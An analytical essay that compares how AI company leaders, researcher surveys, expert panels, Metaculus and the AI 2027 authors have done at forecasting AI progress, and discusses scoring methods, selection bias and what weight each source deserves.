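AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 12 forecasts on its list by 15 August 2026, and only one of those had come true. In October, Todd reviewed the previous 18 months and concluded that company leaders had been "only a little" too optimistic. He wrote that anyone who assumed that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

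The Ledger settled five forecasts: Hinton's on radiologists, Musk's for 2025, Altman's on agents, Amodei's on code, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's on AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Only the last was a hit. DeepMind's model scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, exactly the gold-medal standard. But Yudkowsky doesn't run an AI company, and he never said that AI would win. In an exchange with the researcher Paul Christiano, he put the chance at 16% or more, which was closer to the truth than Christiano's 8%.

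Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of forecasts. The Ledger collects what it calls the loudest predictions, and people remember those partly because they were extreme. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* is even more selective. It lists 44 statements, six of them by Musk and several of those about self-driving cars. It includes only misses, so it can't show how often anyone is right.

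The two scorecards also treat lateness differently. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a month late as wrong, the same as one that never comes true. Todd's rule allows three times the stated wait. Amodei's six-month forecast took 18 months to come true inside Anthropic, which is exactly the limit under that rule. The rule is meant for short forecasts and would allow far too much time for long ones. Simon's 20-year forecast, for example, would have had until 2025 to come true.

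The periods also differ. Hinton spoke nine years before the start of the period Todd's review covers. The Ledger's August tally included no settled predictions with deadlines after 2025, so it came too early to cover the research intern or most of the results in mathematics.

Depending on these choices, the same facts give the leaders a record of anywhere from zero out of three to four out of five. Without Hinton and Yudkowsky, three of the Ledger's forecasts remain, by Musk, Altman and Amodei, and all three missed their dates. If each forecast is allowed three times its stated wait, Altman's counts as correct, and so does Amodei's if code at Anthropic is enough. Adding the two later forecasts, Schmidt's on mathematics and Altman's on the intern, brings the total to four out of five.

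A fair summary lies between the two extremes. If Amodei's forecast counts as a miss, three of the five forecasts came true, one of them late. Counting his as late but correct would mean replacing his claim with a much smaller one. OpenAI also evaluated its own intern. Three out of five is much better than the Ledger's headline suggests, though the sample is very small.

The type of forecast seems to matter more than who made it. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says he thinks the prediction that AI would get much better very fast has clearly come true, but the prediction that it would transform the world hasn't. The Ledger's list fits this fairly well. Its one correct forecast was about a test score, while three of its four misses, on radiologists, agents and code, were about how people work. The Ledger judged Hinton's forecast on radiologists by the number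 of jobs, even though he had been talking about ability. The fourth miss, Musk's 2025 forecast, is an exception because it was about ability, and it was also the most sweeping of the five. Todd's review relies heavily on benchmarks and company revenue, where progress has been fastest.

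## How surveys and forecasters have done, and what weight leaders deserve

AI leaders have missed several of their own deadlines, but on the questions settled since 2024, most other forecasters expected too little progress. The missed deadlines alone are therefore not a good reason to ignore the leaders.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants who had published at six leading AI venues, about four times as many as in 2022.

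The 69-year gap between their median dates for automating every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) is hard to justify. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't fully explain the gap, because the second question was about when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. Some respondents may have had in mind jobs such as priest, where people want a human, and others may not have thought about the question for long.

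The answers also changed quickly. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the one for every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

Analysts must make further judgments to turn thousands of answers into one date. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. How they combine them can matter a lot. If three people's forecasts reach 50% in 2030, 2045 and 2150, the median year is 2045 but the mean is 2075.

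Forecasts about particular tasks are a better test of the researchers' judgment, because some can already be checked. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. More than 1,000 researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. Twenty-one months after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

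A median of 2054 leaves some chance of a much earlier date, so these early results don't by themselves prove bad judgment. But the errors have mostly been in the same direction. In 2023 the median respondent also gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. That forecast can't be judged yet, although Anthropic's own estimate is that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research work in August 2026.

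### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed the same people since the summer of 2025. It includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, along with about 1,400 members of the public. It also includes 60 *superforecasters*, who were unusually accurate in earlier contests to predict political events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI leaders' warnings.

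The leaders were closer on test scores. Todd, a member of the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was more than most panelists expected, and AI passed it a year early. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the same date. That was well above the average forecast for experts, superforecasters and the public, and AI reached 53% a year early.

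The panel forecast time horizons in the spring of 2026, when the best 80% horizon on METR's test was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

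Panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, with a median of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Starting from Mythos Preview's result, the horizon would reach eight hours in under six months if it doubled every four months, and in about ten months if it doubled every seven. All three groups therefore seem to have expected a sharp slowdown.

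Their revenue forecasts were too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But most panelists correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

The panel's date for AGI is much later than the leaders' dates, but its definition is strict. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

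People often quote 2050 as the date by which experts give AGI even odds, but it applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. For someone who holds exactly the median views, the overall chance by 2050 is:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Their conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. By the same arithmetic, their overall chance is 20% by 2039.

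### Forecasters who follow AI closely

People with less impressive credentials did better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruits from the newsletter and social media posts of a project called AI Digest, forecast the year's progress. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts and the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

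| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

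They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, whereas most LEAP panelists, although they answered months later, predicted a lower score for a date a year further out. Even the more optimistic group underestimated revenue by nearly half, perhaps partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure for OpenAI.

Their success at forecasting benchmarks is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI compared those who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and the two groups forecast the benchmarks about equally well. The group expecting them later was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect test scores to rise fast and still think AGI is decades away if they doubt that the tests measure what matters for AGI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, holds roughly that position.

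It is naive to take these forecasters' good benchmark scores as support for their 2030 date for human-level AI, because the same scores would support the other group's later dates equally well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also treats this inference as naive.

### Metaculus and Sentinel

Metaculus has the longest continuous record of AGI forecasts. In 2020 its forecasters thought AGI was about 50 years away. By August 2025, its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,741 forecasters and a median forecast of July 2032. On 15 March 2026 the median was September 2032, according to a copy of the page saved by the Longterm Wiki.

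The combined forecast is very uncertain, and in August 2025 its middle half spanned 14 years, from November 2027 to December 2041. The question requires some robotic skills, so an AI that could do every computer job might not qualify. But 80,000 Hours thinks the definition is too easy to meet in another way, because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas.

These forecasts all came before METR's November assessment of Anthropic. That month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That is earlier than Metaculus's spring median, although superhuman AI seems to be the harder milestone.

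### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's changes of mind are the best documented. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, described month by month how AI might automate coding and then become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a good record. In a similar scenario written in August 2021, he foresaw reasoning in written steps, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

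The year in the title was the authors' *mode*, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were later. The two can differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. Suppose somebody gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% after that. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

The next table shows Kokotajlo's and his co-author Eli Lifland's median forecasts for when AI will match top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Most come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 row subtracts a year and a half because the AI Futures Project says both medians moved earlier by that much.

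| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 (Lifland: July) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the group's forecasters gave this milestone a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028. The most confident of them therefore have a median of 2027 or earlier, a return to Kokotajlo's position in early 2024.

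The group's longer forecasts in late 2025 caused a lot of confusion. The group published a new forecasting model in December, and several newspapers compared its median with the old mode, which made the change look bigger than it was. Some also mistook the website's default result, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's view. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relayed the Guardian's account in January, gave the new date for superintelligence as 2034. A news story still used that date in October 2026, after the group had shortened its forecasts twice. The group shortened them again in November.

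In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

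The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, but counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders wrote the scenario themselves, but they chose the method that made it look worse, which makes their grading easier to trust. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

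The scenario reaches superintelligence 33 months after its publication. At 75% of that pace, the same events would take 44 months and end around December 2028, and at 65% they would end in mid-2029. These dates are rough because the grades mostly cover test scores, revenue and computing power. Naam found the scenario more than a hundredfold too optimistic about the length of real tasks that agents can complete.

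### Forecasters who move together

Many other forecasters revised their dates in the same order. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks named people who have published at least two dated forecasts using roughly similar definitions. From 2023 to early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

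Some of this is a reasonable response to shared news. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said many people lengthened their timelines in 2025 as they realized how uneven AI's abilities were. Coding agents then improved a lot in early 2026.

Forecasters influence one another. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him. In August 2026 he assumed that AI's help to programmers would grow more slowly than his own evidence suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. The AI Futures Project also gives some weight to what researchers inside AI companies say. Agreement among a dozen of these forecasters is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen independent ones.

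FutureSearch adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. If someone gives AGI a 40% chance by some date, and thinks new evidence is as likely to raise that figure to 60% as to lower it, the lower figure must be 20%. Someone who expects only a rise should raise the forecast now. Zvi makes this complaint about November 2026, arguing that people waited for METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their internal pace.

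### An old pattern in predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. A date about twenty years away is close enough to interest people but far enough off that the predictor will seldom be held accountable for it.

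The main expert medians still fit this pattern. AI Impacts' median of 2047 was 24 years away when researchers answered in 2023, and LEAP's median of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. This is a reason to doubt that the medians come from detailed knowledge of AI, though they could still be right. Leaders' forecasts of one to five years don't fit the pattern, and they are at least easier to check, because most leaders will still be in their jobs when the dates arrive.

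### What leaders know and what they gain

AI leaders see new models months before outsiders do and know what their companies plan to train next. 80,000 Hours considers them among the most accurate about recent progress, even though they have been too optimistic. The AI Futures Project argues that if nobody inside the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to expect it not to happen. Some insiders do expect it, so that must count at least a little in its favor.

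Company leaders also profit from being believed. A company that says AGI is near can raise money and hire people more easily, and Nvidia sells more chips. This is a good reason to discount vague announcements, but a weaker reason to discount specific claims that outsiders can check. Companies also don't always exaggerate. According to METR, Anthropic's public report in August 2026 understated how much the company's progress had accelerated.

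Selection would skew leaders' forecasts toward earlier dates even if every leader were honest. People who think AGI is near are more likely to start AI companies, and reporters are more likely to quote the boldest of them. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people make sincere estimates that average 2040, with a standard deviation of five years. If the ten with the earliest dates become the leaders, their average will be about 2027. Real selection is less extreme, since people start companies for many reasons, but it could easily shift the average by several years. Selection affects other groups too. Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and academics who expected AGI soon may have left for industry.

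A reader who replied to *The case for AGI by 2030*, an earlier version of Todd's argument, concluded that chief executives' statements are weak evidence and that outside experts deserve more trust. The reader cited the surveyed researchers' date of 2116 and a survey in which the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. The objection was sensible in 2025, but researchers and superforecasters have since made larger errors than the executives on mathematics and revenue, so it is no longer clear that they judge the pace of AI better.

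How much weight a forecast deserves also depends on how clearly it defines its terms. The investor Nathan Benaich has published an annual *State of AI Report* since 2018 and grades his own predictions each year. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that of his ten predictions from 2025, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. The last of his nine new predictions for the following year is just "AGI 2027". Benaich doesn't define it, so in a year's time he could declare almost any outcome a success or a failure.

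Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows a better way to treat such a claim. It turns Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" into a checkable milestone and gives that milestone about a 6% chance. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise definition and for intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders adjust their trust in Anthropic before the final date.

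Leaders' forecasts deserve the most weight on what their own systems will soon be able to do, because leaders have private information about this and outsiders can soon check the forecasts. Their forecasts of when AI will do nearly all computer work deserve much less weight. Nobody has a track record on that question, and correctly predicting how AI would do on a mathematics test doesn't show that a person knows when it will gain the remaining abilities.

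### Why one outcome can't settle a 2027 forecast

When a forecaster gives a moderate probability, we learn little about them from the outcome, even if the forecast was well defined. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts of when AI will take over software engineering at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. Interpolating between those dates, Kokotajlo gave about a 52% chance by the end of 2027 and Lifland about 20%.

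A common way to score a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The third row adds an invented executive who is 95% sure.

| Forecaster | Chance by the end of 2027 | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 52% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
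| Lifland | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Confident executive | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

Kokotajlo gave it a 52% chance and Lifland gave it 20%. If it happens, the evidence will favor Kokotajlo's forecast by only 52 to 20, or 2.6 to 1, and someone who trusted them equally beforehand should become about 72% confident in Kokotajlo's. If it doesn't happen, the evidence will favor Lifland's forecast by 80 to 48, or about 1.7 to 1, and that person should become about 63% confident in Lifland's.

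It would typically take 12 to 14 independent questions with this much disagreement to favor one forecaster over the other by 20 to 1. The arrival of AGI is only one such question, and the milestones leading up to it aren't independent. A miss would count far more against the executive, because an event with a 95% chance should fail to happen only one time in 20. Musk's unqualified predictions with short deadlines are therefore much easier to judge than Legg's even odds for 2028.

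Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of settled forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses, and want institutions independent of the AI companies to do more of the forecasting. Predictions about intermediate steps would help most, particularly predictions about real work, where forecasters have the least data and AI leaders have shared little of theirs.
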